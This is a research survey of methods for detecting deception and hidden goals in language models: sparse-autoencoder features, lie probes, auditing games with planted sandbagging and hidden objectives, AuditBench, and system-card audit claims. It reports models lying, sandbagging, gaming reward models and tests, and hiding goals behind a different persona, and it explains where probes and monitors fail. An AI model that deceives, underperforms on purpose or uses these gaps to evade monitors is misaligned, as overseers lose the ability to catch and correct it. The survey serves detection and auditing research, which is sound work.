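Sparse autoencoders offer another way to search without labelled lies, since their dictionaries already contain entries that seem to be about deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested some of these entries in a game adapted from Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. They gave each model an invented record of a game that had reached a critical decision in its sixth round, and made it the hidden leader of one faction. The other players demanded to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but no penalty was enforced, and telling the truth probably meant losing. All 38 models lied at least once in 2 to 30 trials each.

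The researchers then looked at SAE features for a Gemma model. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning deception-related features up or down. In a version of the game with snails and slugs, the model, playing the Slugmaster, still claimed to be a snail whichever way they turned the features. With the same tool, they could stop it from mentioning bananas by turning down a feature for bananas.

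The figure of 38 models applies only to the lying. The tests of individual deception entries covered far fewer models, and DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. The automatic labels are another weakness because they describe the texts that activate an entry. An entry labelled "falsehoods in political speech" may respond to text about politicians who lie, and there is no particular reason to expect it to activate when the model itself lies about being a snail. The one active entry, "secrecy in interactions", is also hard to interpret. The whole game is about secret roles, so the entry might be just as active when a model admits its role. The banana test was a useful control because it showed that the tool could change the output, but suppressing a topic may be much easier than changing a decision.

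DeLeeuw and colleagues' second experiment had a more positive result, but it tested a different behaviour. They gave a model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, and SAE activations clearly separated replies in which the model made the trade from refusals. The features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code. These features may only reflect whether the model made the trade, which is already clear from reading the reply.

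Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had more success at changing behaviour. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model a secret word, said the word should stay hidden, and then asked for it. Turning down ten features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously concealed it. Turning down just two of the ten, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", was enough, while other pairs from the ten worked 45.8 per cent of the time on average.

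However, Lim and colleagues count withholding a word on instruction as deception, so their model could be "deceptive" without saying anything false. Their intervention was also drastic, since they subtracted five times a feature's activation, leaving it at minus four times its original strength rather than at zero. Turning the ten features up should have increased concealment, but it made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had been hiding it. The features clearly affect the output, but some of the effect may come from disrupting the model.

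### Probes that catch some kinds of lie

Most current detectors are probes trained on labelled examples of honest and dishonest replies. A probe gives each reply a score, and researchers choose a threshold above which a reply counts as a lie. The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest replies that score above the threshold, or 1 minus the specificity. Many studies also report *AUROC*, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

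In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a linear probe that caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the code had set the threshold for flagging a lie using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe's score for a reply is an average over its tokens. When they based the threshold on whole replies, leaving the probe and its scores unchanged, it caught 73.2 per cent of the lies in one role-playing test, down from 96.

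Results also depend on the kind of lie. Liars' Bench, a set of tests that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, includes several kinds, and Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors did little better than chance on many of them. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, examined four of its tests in more detail. They trained probes on other examples of lying, then applied them to an early and a later layer of a 24-billion-parameter model. These are the results for an ordinary linear probe, with the early layer first:

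| What the model lies about | Lies caught | AUROC | AUROC after training on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its identity, such as whether it is human | 91%, 99% | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 8%, 10% | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| The answer to a question with harmful uses | 96%, 76% | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something harmful | 1%, 0% | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

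The table reports no false-positive rates, but its other figures put a limit on them. Suppose we pick one lie and one honest reply at random. The chance that the lie is above the threshold and the honest reply below it is sensitivity × specificity. Whenever that happens, the lie has the higher score, so

AUROC ≥ sensitivity × specificity.

For harmful questions at the later layer, the probe caught 76 per cent of the lies, but it must also have flagged at least 59 per cent of the honest answers, because 0.31 ≥ 0.76 × specificity limits specificity to about 41 per cent. Even for lies about identity, where it did best, it must have flagged at least about 15 per cent of honest answers.

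The last column comes from a separate probe, which was applied to the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive. Moustafa and colleagues trained this probe on half the examples in each test and scored it on the other half. It perfectly separated lies about gender from honest replies, although the general probe had missed nine in ten of those lies. The separate probe may have used some difference between the two groups other than honesty. The general probe's AUROC of 0.13 means that it usually scored honest replies higher than lies, so it had picked up a real difference but in the wrong direction.

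Some of the "lies" may also have been mislabelled. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the labels on another model's answers in the test of harmful questions. The new labels differed from the originals for 34 per cent of the answers marked as lies and 13 per cent of those marked as honest.

### Lies that training put there

A model that lies because its prompt asks it to may differ from one that learned to lie during training, and the second case is more worrying for an auditor. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers trained to study this kind of lying, and found limited evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to deny having a secret might have learned only to produce the denial, without believing that it has one.

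They therefore trained 13 planted models whose written reasoning mentions the hidden belief. One is trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes the feminine form, "je suis allée". It does this without being asked about gender, which suggests it holds the belief and hasn't just memorised a denial.

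A probe built like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median *balanced accuracy* (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on the planted models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so some of the loss came from thresholds that didn't suit the new lies. A language model that read the planted models' reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

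A more flexible detector doesn't necessarily generalise better. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Deliberate underperformance was nearly impossible to detect after training on other kinds of lie. In one exception, training on false claims of being unable to produce text art helped detect models that pretended to be bad at chess. Both involve a claimed inability, and Hopkins and colleagues think their detectors learned such surface similarities rather than a general concept of deceit.

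### More examples and larger probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the best case for probes so far in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a falsehood that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. This solves much of the labelling problem, because the text contains the evidence that the model knows the statement is false. They trained several probes on these conversations, including a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once.

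They then used the probes to monitor AI agents, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden task alongside their official one. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe for each agent caught more of the relevant steps than language models that read the agent's actions. The gap was largest in one model, where the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than the main competing monitor. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data. A probe this flexible could learn the task by itself, but memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its success on agents, which looked very different from most of its training examples. The false-positive rate is less certain because the researchers set the threshold on the test data, and in real use they would have to choose it beforehand.

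A text-only monitor has an advantage when it can check the facts. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that a small judge model reading only the text did much better than expected in a lie-detection competition, partly because it could use its own knowledge to guess what the other model knew. It couldn't do this when a model lied about itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested such a case with two planted models that deny the same hidden goal. Only one is lying, but with the reasoning removed, their conversations have the same structure. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

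They also tested the kind of planted models on which Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed. Across eight models, seven of them made by Cooney's team, the median AUROC was 0.908. This partly reverses a four-month-old negative result and shows that the earlier probes missed information available in these models. But comparing how likely each model was to admit or deny lying when asked did about as well, with a median of 0.913. For these hidden goals, the activations offered no clear advantage over the model's answer probabilities.

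The eighth model shows how a good detector can still miss a goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaves normally with users on the free plan. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials when the system prompt described a business customer, but only 2 per cent of denials of the same goal when the prompt described a free user. The second result is no better than flagging replies at random.

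The weights were identical in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly detected no lie, but an auditor who asked only as a free user would have missed the goal. Something similar may explain the probe's worst result, which was on a model that underperforms at mathematics. AUROC for that model's denials was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

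### One false statement, several explanations

In one of Hopkins and colleagues' tests, a model plays the spokesperson of a drug company that has recalled a painkiller. The prompt says that the cause may be contamination, but that the company wants to emphasise a packaging defect. The model tells a customer that packaging was the reason. Similar words could come from quite different processes, and detectors with different targets should respond to different ones:

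| What is happening | Detector of known falsehoods | Detector of intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the cause and wants the customer to believe something else | Should respond | Should respond |
| It knows the cause, but treats the exchange as fiction | Unclear | Should not respond |
| It believes that packaging was the cause | Should not respond | Should not respond |
| It mentions only a real packaging defect, to hide the contamination | Should not respond | Should respond |

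Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus mainly on *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that many published tests can't distinguish it from simpler misleading behaviour. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to, and a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may just have learned that whining works. A poker player, however, bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog, so a detector of strategic deception that doesn't respond to it could be working correctly.

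Role-play is hard to separate from deception in practice. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret agent who must decide whether to tell the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it surrounded the lie with descriptions of its rigid posture and unwavering eyes, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come from real users, most rated them much less plausible than genuine prompts. The same doubt applies to the snails and slugs. The model may represent that it is playing a deceptive character, in which case a feature for its own deception might have nothing to detect.

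Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it still identified itself as Qwen after they invited it to stop role-playing. A test could therefore be wrong to label "I am Qwen" as a lie because the model called itself Gemini in another conversation. A probe trained on such labels may learn to detect the change of context instead of deception.

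A model can also be wrong about why it chose an answer. Hopkins and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which a star always marked the right answer. When they put the star next to a wrong answer, models often chose it and then justified the choice without mentioning the star. The explanation may not be a lie, because the part of the computation that writes it may have no access to what caused the choice. People do something similar when they sincerely give a false reason for their own behaviour. In that case, even a perfect detector of known falsehoods would find nothing, although the explanation is misleading.

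Some evidence suggests that activations can separate lies from errors. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained one small GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, and another to always give wrong answers. A measure of how many directions the activations spread over was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high for the first model's triggered lies as for the same wrong answers from the second. Nyoma attributes this to conflict with what the first model knows. However, only the first model's prompts contained the trigger, which could account for some of the difference. The measure was also higher for lies than for honest answers in larger models that nobody had trained to lie, and matching the prompts' length in one of them didn't remove the gap. But most of those lies were role-play, and honest mistakes also raised the measure in the smallest of these models.

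Even strategic lies may not share a mechanism. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* examines how descriptions of intent, such as "deceptive", relate to the algorithms a network runs. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Its opponents can learn to expect them, yet the program may have no part that represents a discovered attack, because it finds each one by searching through possible moves. Language models don't work like this, but their deception could also be a pattern in their behavior, with no single feature that switches on. Searching the activations for a deception feature would then find nothing, even in a model that deceives regularly.

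### What a fair test would need

The most basic requirement for testing a lie detector is evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and believes it in the conversation where the lie occurs. Cooney and colleagues recommend checking the belief in several settings and avoiding prompts that could create it. They acknowledge that proving a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method can already expose. A detector's measured sensitivity may therefore overstate how well it catches the lies that are hardest to find, such as those that never appear in written reasoning.

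Each lie also needs an honest counterpart that is as similar as possible, like the matching denials from two planted models. Role-play and honest mistakes should be separate groups, to show whether the detector responds to those instead. Researchers should select candidate SAE features by how they activate on verified lies and honest counterparts, rather than by their labels, and then test them on new lies. Comparing lies with honest counterparts would show whether "secrecy in interactions" is active whenever the game comes up.

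Researchers should test a lie detector on lies that differ in kind from its training examples, since its performance on familiar lies does little to predict its performance on others. They should set the detection threshold in advance, using ordinary honest replies, and report the false positive and false negative rates at that threshold. They should also vary the user and the situation, because the Bird Labs model would have passed or failed depending on which customer the auditor pretended to be.

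None of this covers a model that has learned to avoid the detector. Nyoma told models to make their lies look natural and found the lies just as easy to detect, but that is a much weaker test than training a model to evade the detector. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their planted models to evade detection, and they want future tests to include such training. They conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is at least a 95 per cent chance that this model doesn't believe it has this goal", though the detectors may still help as one tool among several. Smith and colleagues add that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. A detector trained on simpler lies might already catch strategic deception, but without those examples researchers can't measure how often it does.

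## Audits of models with planted behaviours

Auditors can measure how often they miss problems only if someone knows which problems exist, and nobody knows that for released models. Suppose an audit reports hidden problems in 3 of 20 released models. The audit missed nothing if only those three have one, but it missed 17 of 20, or 85 per cent, if they all do, and the auditors can't tell from their results which is true. If researchers had planted a problem in each of the 20 models, they would know that the *miss rate* (1 minus the sensitivity) was 85 per cent.

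Researchers usually run such a test as an *auditing game*. A red team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a blue team tries to find it without being told what it is. The game evaluates the whole audit, including which tools the auditors choose and how they interpret the results, whereas the tests in the previous section scored individual lie detectors.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

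Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that grades replies during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that the tools included SAEs and that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features, which is the kind of discovery that defenders of SAEs have in mind.

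Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives a miss rate of 25 per cent, but four attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 1 to 81 per cent. All four teams also examined the same model, so their results can't show how much success depends on the model.

Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers had agents replay it many times. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often stuck with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

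Winning the game depended largely on interpretability tools and access to the model's training data, and an outside auditor may have neither. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Anthropic tested two other agents on easier or broader tasks. One builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it, but that figure applies only when someone already suspects the right behaviour. The other agent looks for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted ones, though it produced many transcripts that a person then had to read.

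### A game that included harmless models

The blue teams in the first game knew that their model had a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test more like a real audit by including harmless models. They gave a blue team five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed an ability by underperforming on a test. A password restored those two models' performance, so the red team could confirm that the models still had the ability.

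In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, but it could not train the models. It had to give a probability that each model was sandbagging. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models:

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
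| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, the sandbagger Oak. It flagged all three harmless models and missed the other sandbagger, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Calling all five models harmless would have given three correct answers. The team's probabilities that each model was sandbagging are probably exaggerated, because winning required at least 90 per cent for every sandbagger and at most 50 per cent for every harmless model.

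Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly lucky. Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking challenges, where the team put the probability of sandbagging at 75 per cent. The team gave a higher probability, 92 per cent, for a set of reasoning problems on which Oak wasn't sandbagging.

The team based most of its predictions on whether prompting raised a model's score. Harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. Reading transcripts also produced false alarms. One automated analyst flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 per cent as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew was effectively a copy of a weak model that the team already knew to be harmless, but they expected Yew to be more capable and read its failures as deliberate.

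### The probes that were right about Cedar

Probes gave the team its best evidence about Cedar in phase one. The team had trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from its activations when it played a dishonest one. On many of the tests, Cedar's deception scores were high compared with those from ordinary conversations and from the harmless reference model. No other model showed such a consistent pattern. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when they supplied the password, even after allowing for whether its answers were correct.

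The blue team didn't rely on the probes' high scores. On Baobab and Oak, the probes also responded to harmless habits, and the team had no clean way to subtract those responses. Maple's scores also looked high because the team had compared them with a small set of conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. The team had checked the probes on held-out examples but still couldn't tell whether the probes detected deception or something that usually goes with it.

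The checks did prevent one mistake. The team told each model to sandbag and checked whether its deception scores rose as its performance fell. Oak's scores didn't rise, so the team disregarded its probes. The researchers later found that this was right, because those probes scored Oak no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. Without this positive control, the team might have taken low scores as evidence that Oak was honest.

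The audit might have failed even with SAEs. When the researchers tried them after the game, some prominent features in the two sandbagging models related to errors, hedging and refusal. But the most active feature in the unmodified Llama model on the same tests was about refusing an unethical request, which could also have looked like sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped a team that didn't know the answers.

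### What training added

In phase two, the blue team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and watched for a jump in their scores. Cedar improved sharply across several tests, and the team became almost certain that it was sandbagging. Maple didn't improve sharply, and the team became less suspicious of it. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges or on Yew, and by then it doubted that Oak was sandbagging. The team finished with two correct answers out of five.

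Later experiments suggest that the missing run would have identified Oak as sandbagging, since Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 percentage points after one demonstration. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so some of the improvement was ordinary learning. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also gained 10 points on a science test. Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers may find it easier to remove sandbagging by training than to establish whether a model was sandbagging.

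The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, a different one each time. It cleared none of the three harmless models in phase one and one in phase two. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game. But the results do show that competent auditors can spend 160 hours on five models and still declare a sandbagger safe.

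### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

AuditBench provides enough attempts to estimate rates. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training the model on either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

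The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. This design follows a proposal in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* to judge auditing tools by how much they improve an agent's results on standard tests. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration. It ended each investigation with ten predictions and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

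With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent, so the agent still missed the behaviour 42 per cent of the time. With this tool, a second model writes many varied openings, and the audited model continues them as raw text instead of replying in a chat. Two other black-box tools that generated varied inputs reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

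The five white-box tools did less well. They included SAEs, two ways of steering the model by adding a direction to its activations, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The fifth was the *logit lens*, which treats activations from an earlier layer as if they came from the last one and lists the words they would produce. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

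| How they planted the behaviour | How they discouraged confessions | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of not confessing | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Examples of not confessing | About 34% either way |
| Documents | Examples plus a penalty for confessing | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Examples plus a penalty for confessing | 3.8 points lower |

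The tools therefore helped clearly in only one of the four groups. Even that result may overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers had developed them on 12 models from the first two groups. Their main example of SAEs helping comes from one of those 12, a model with planted scepticism of AI regulation, where SAEs raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. In the last group, which was the hardest, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

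### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

Some tools revealed plenty about the planted behaviour without helping the auditing agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. In the simplest case, the tool has to show evidence of the behaviour and the agent has to recognise it. If a tool shows a clue in 80 of 100 models and the agent follows it up correctly in half of those, the audit succeeds in only 40, even though the tool would score 80 per cent if tested alone.

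The agent failed at the second step in several ways, including not using the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic version of text completion, the agent never called it. On the document-planted behaviours that the automated version reliably revealed, the agent with the basic version succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs.

Other tools distracted the agent from better leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. The agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, from 35.5 per cent with no extra tool. Summaries of conversations from another auditing program had a similar but smaller effect. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries.

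In other runs, the agent saw the right evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One model's planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests checked for. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had a similar result for a different reason, because it noticed what the probes showed about Cedar but didn't trust it.

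A tool's miss rate can also depend on which version an auditor uses. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new version of honesty steering, with different training data and a different way of applying the direction. On the AuditBench models trained on documents, its success rate was 83 to 91 per cent, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original version and 42 to 44 per cent without steering. The new version does about as well on these models as the best black-box tool, so the finding that white-box tools lag behind has been partly reversed for the easier half of the benchmark.

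*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that some activation oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery, one oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than guessing. But the difference between the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated cases with flattery from those without, with an AUROC of 0.83. An auditor who read only the answers would have concluded that the activations held no sign of flattery.

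### Being told that there is something to find

AuditBench contains no clean models, and the agent's instructions tell it to identify a planted behaviour. The agent never has to decide whether a model has one, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. If the sandbagging game had likewise left out harmless models and contained only Cedar and Oak, the blue team would have scored one out of two in phase one, and nobody would have learned that it also flagged every harmless model.

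Allowing the agent ten guesses also makes the task easier. Someone who had the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 10/14, or 71 per cent, of the time, which is better than the best tool. The agent didn't have the list, so this isn't a fair baseline for it. But a developer who received ten suspicions about a new model would have to investigate all of them, without a judge to say which one was right. The scoring is too strict in one respect, because an agent fails if it reports one of Llama's own faults instead of the planted behaviour.

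Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, included harmless models in their test. Their agent had to decide whether a customer had adapted a model for harmful purposes, and it could examine the customer's training data and the original model. With all its tools, it caught 56.2 per cent of the harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The five harmless models were each audited 20 times, so that rate amounts to one false alarm in 100 audits. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that alarm, the agent would have caught only 6.2 per cent of the harmful cases. The detection rate is therefore much less certain than its decimal place suggests, because it depends on the result of one audit of a harmless model.

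These rates are most useful for comparing tools on the same models. They also give a reason to doubt a clean audit by a similar agent, because the tested agent missed planted behaviours 42 per cent of the time, even with the best tool and the knowledge that something was there. A stronger investigator might miss fewer. Applying the 42 per cent rate to a newly released model also requires assuming that its hidden behaviours would be about as hard to find as the planted ones.

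### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant one by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder and others found that this leaves traces in the model's activations, even on unrelated text, that can reveal what the training was about. A behaviour that developed over the whole of a model's training may not leave such clear traces.

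Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how easy a planted quirk is to detect. They used seven training methods to make 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each quirk, they adjusted the training so that all the models showed it about equally often. White-box tools still did much better on some models than on others, and the ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk. Putting the quirk into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural one might arise, often made it harder to detect.

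Researchers trained some models directly to have a quirk and trained others on the outputs of those models. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the first group but only 16.3 per cent of the time in the second, although both groups showed it at similar rates. In these tests, the oracles could compare each model with a version from before the quirk was planted. Auditors of a new model often have no such version, and the tools generally did worse without one. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

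Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 of these models and found that some had become worse at ordinary conversation. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. If damage from training hides the quirk, tests on damaged models would underrate the logit lens. The correlation doesn't establish that damage is the cause, because the training methods also differed in other ways.

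Taylor and colleagues are similarly unsure about their sandbagging models. They trained the models directly to underperform, so the models may not know they are doing it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might be easier to catch because it would have to reason about when to do so, or harder to catch because it could adapt to the auditors.

White-box tools did less well in the most direct comparison with natural behaviours. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from released models and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, SAEs and natural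 language autoencoders (which describe activations in words) had all helped in earlier auditing games, but here none of them made the agent's predictions better than reading the conversation alone.

Karvonen and colleagues think this is because of what the tools look for. A planted quirk often shows up as an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the auditor can already see. The tools' outputs mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. However, the agent in this experiment had to explain an odd behaviour that had already been identified. Auditors looking for hidden deception have to find the behaviour first, so the result doesn't give a miss rate for that task.

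A natural behaviour could also be used to test an audit method if researchers already knew about it from another source. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a released model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Their ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, but other researchers had found it with a large automated search for prompts. Kane and colleagues trained a small, random subset of the model's parameters on examples of the behaviour, expecting the model to learn it quickly if it already had the tendency.

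Training 5 per cent of those parameters produced 64 per cent of the effect of training all of them. The same amount of training had no effect for two behaviours the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, though the researchers had selected those seven for showing their planted behaviours clearly.

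An auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before using this method, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Even with better tools, researchers can test only on natural behaviours that some search has already found, and those are probably easier to find than the ones that every search has missed.

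## What audits of released models have said about hidden deception

Anthropic explains its release decisions in *system cards*, long reports on each new Claude model's abilities and safety tests. Some of those tests are white-box, meaning that they examine the model's activations. The 2026 cards contain several claims that something is absent. Most of these claims are based on what the model wrote and did, while the white-box tests mainly found things that the outputs had not revealed.

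### What Anthropic reported as absent

The broadest claim is about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model expresses the belief that it has no "significant coherent misaligned goals", meaning unwanted aims that it pursues consistently across situations. Several narrower statements in the card also report an absence:

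| What Anthropic did not find | Where it looked |
|---|---|
| Signs of unexpected coherent goals | Several hundred thousand training transcripts |
| Overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception | Transcripts from use inside the company |
| Clear cover-ups by the final version | Transcripts from use inside the company |
| Messages encoded in the wording of the model's written reasoning | Maths scores after training on paraphrased reasoning |
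| Worrying features when a search accidentally revealed a forbidden answer | SAE features in one transcript |
| Unspoken awareness of being tested, in 71% of test conversations | Descriptions of the model's activations |

Only the last two rows use internal evidence. Anthropic took the lack of worrying features during the search to suggest that the model found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. This is a useful positive control, since it shows that the SAE could detect cheating in this transcript, but the SAE might still have missed a plan to find the answer.

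Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, considers whether a model with misaligned goals could behave well for many months to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, mainly because they were poor at concealment. It adds that it is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of white-box investigation. That statement covers recent earlier models, not Mythos Preview, and includes no detection rate.

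Much of the argument about Mythos Preview also depends on the model being bad at keeping secrets, since tests should then have exposed any hidden goals. In one experiment, Anthropic gave the model a password, told it never to mention the password, even in its reasoning, and had an AI investigator try to extract it. No Claude model in the comparison reliably kept the password secret over long conversations. In another experiment, the model had to take a harmless action 1 per cent of the time. It would need this skill to misbehave so rarely that testers wouldn't notice. It never took the action in 4,000 attempts unless the prompt supplied a random code or suggested a way to make random choices.

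Anthropic is only moderately confident in this argument. The password was in the prompt, which may make it harder to keep secret than something learned in training. The model could also have done badly on purpose.

The claims based on monitoring also depend on how much the monitors read. The monitors found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and none by the final version of the model. But if the final version covered something up in one of every million transcripts on average, even a perfect monitor that read a million of them would have a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing.

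What an audit finds also depends on which transcripts it covers. Monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging, but a separate review of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests found one possible case. The model had gained access to the answers for a prediction task, and it submitted a less accurate answer than it could have to avoid looking suspicious. The two findings don't conflict, but someone who read only the first would get the wrong impression.

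### Turning activations into sentences

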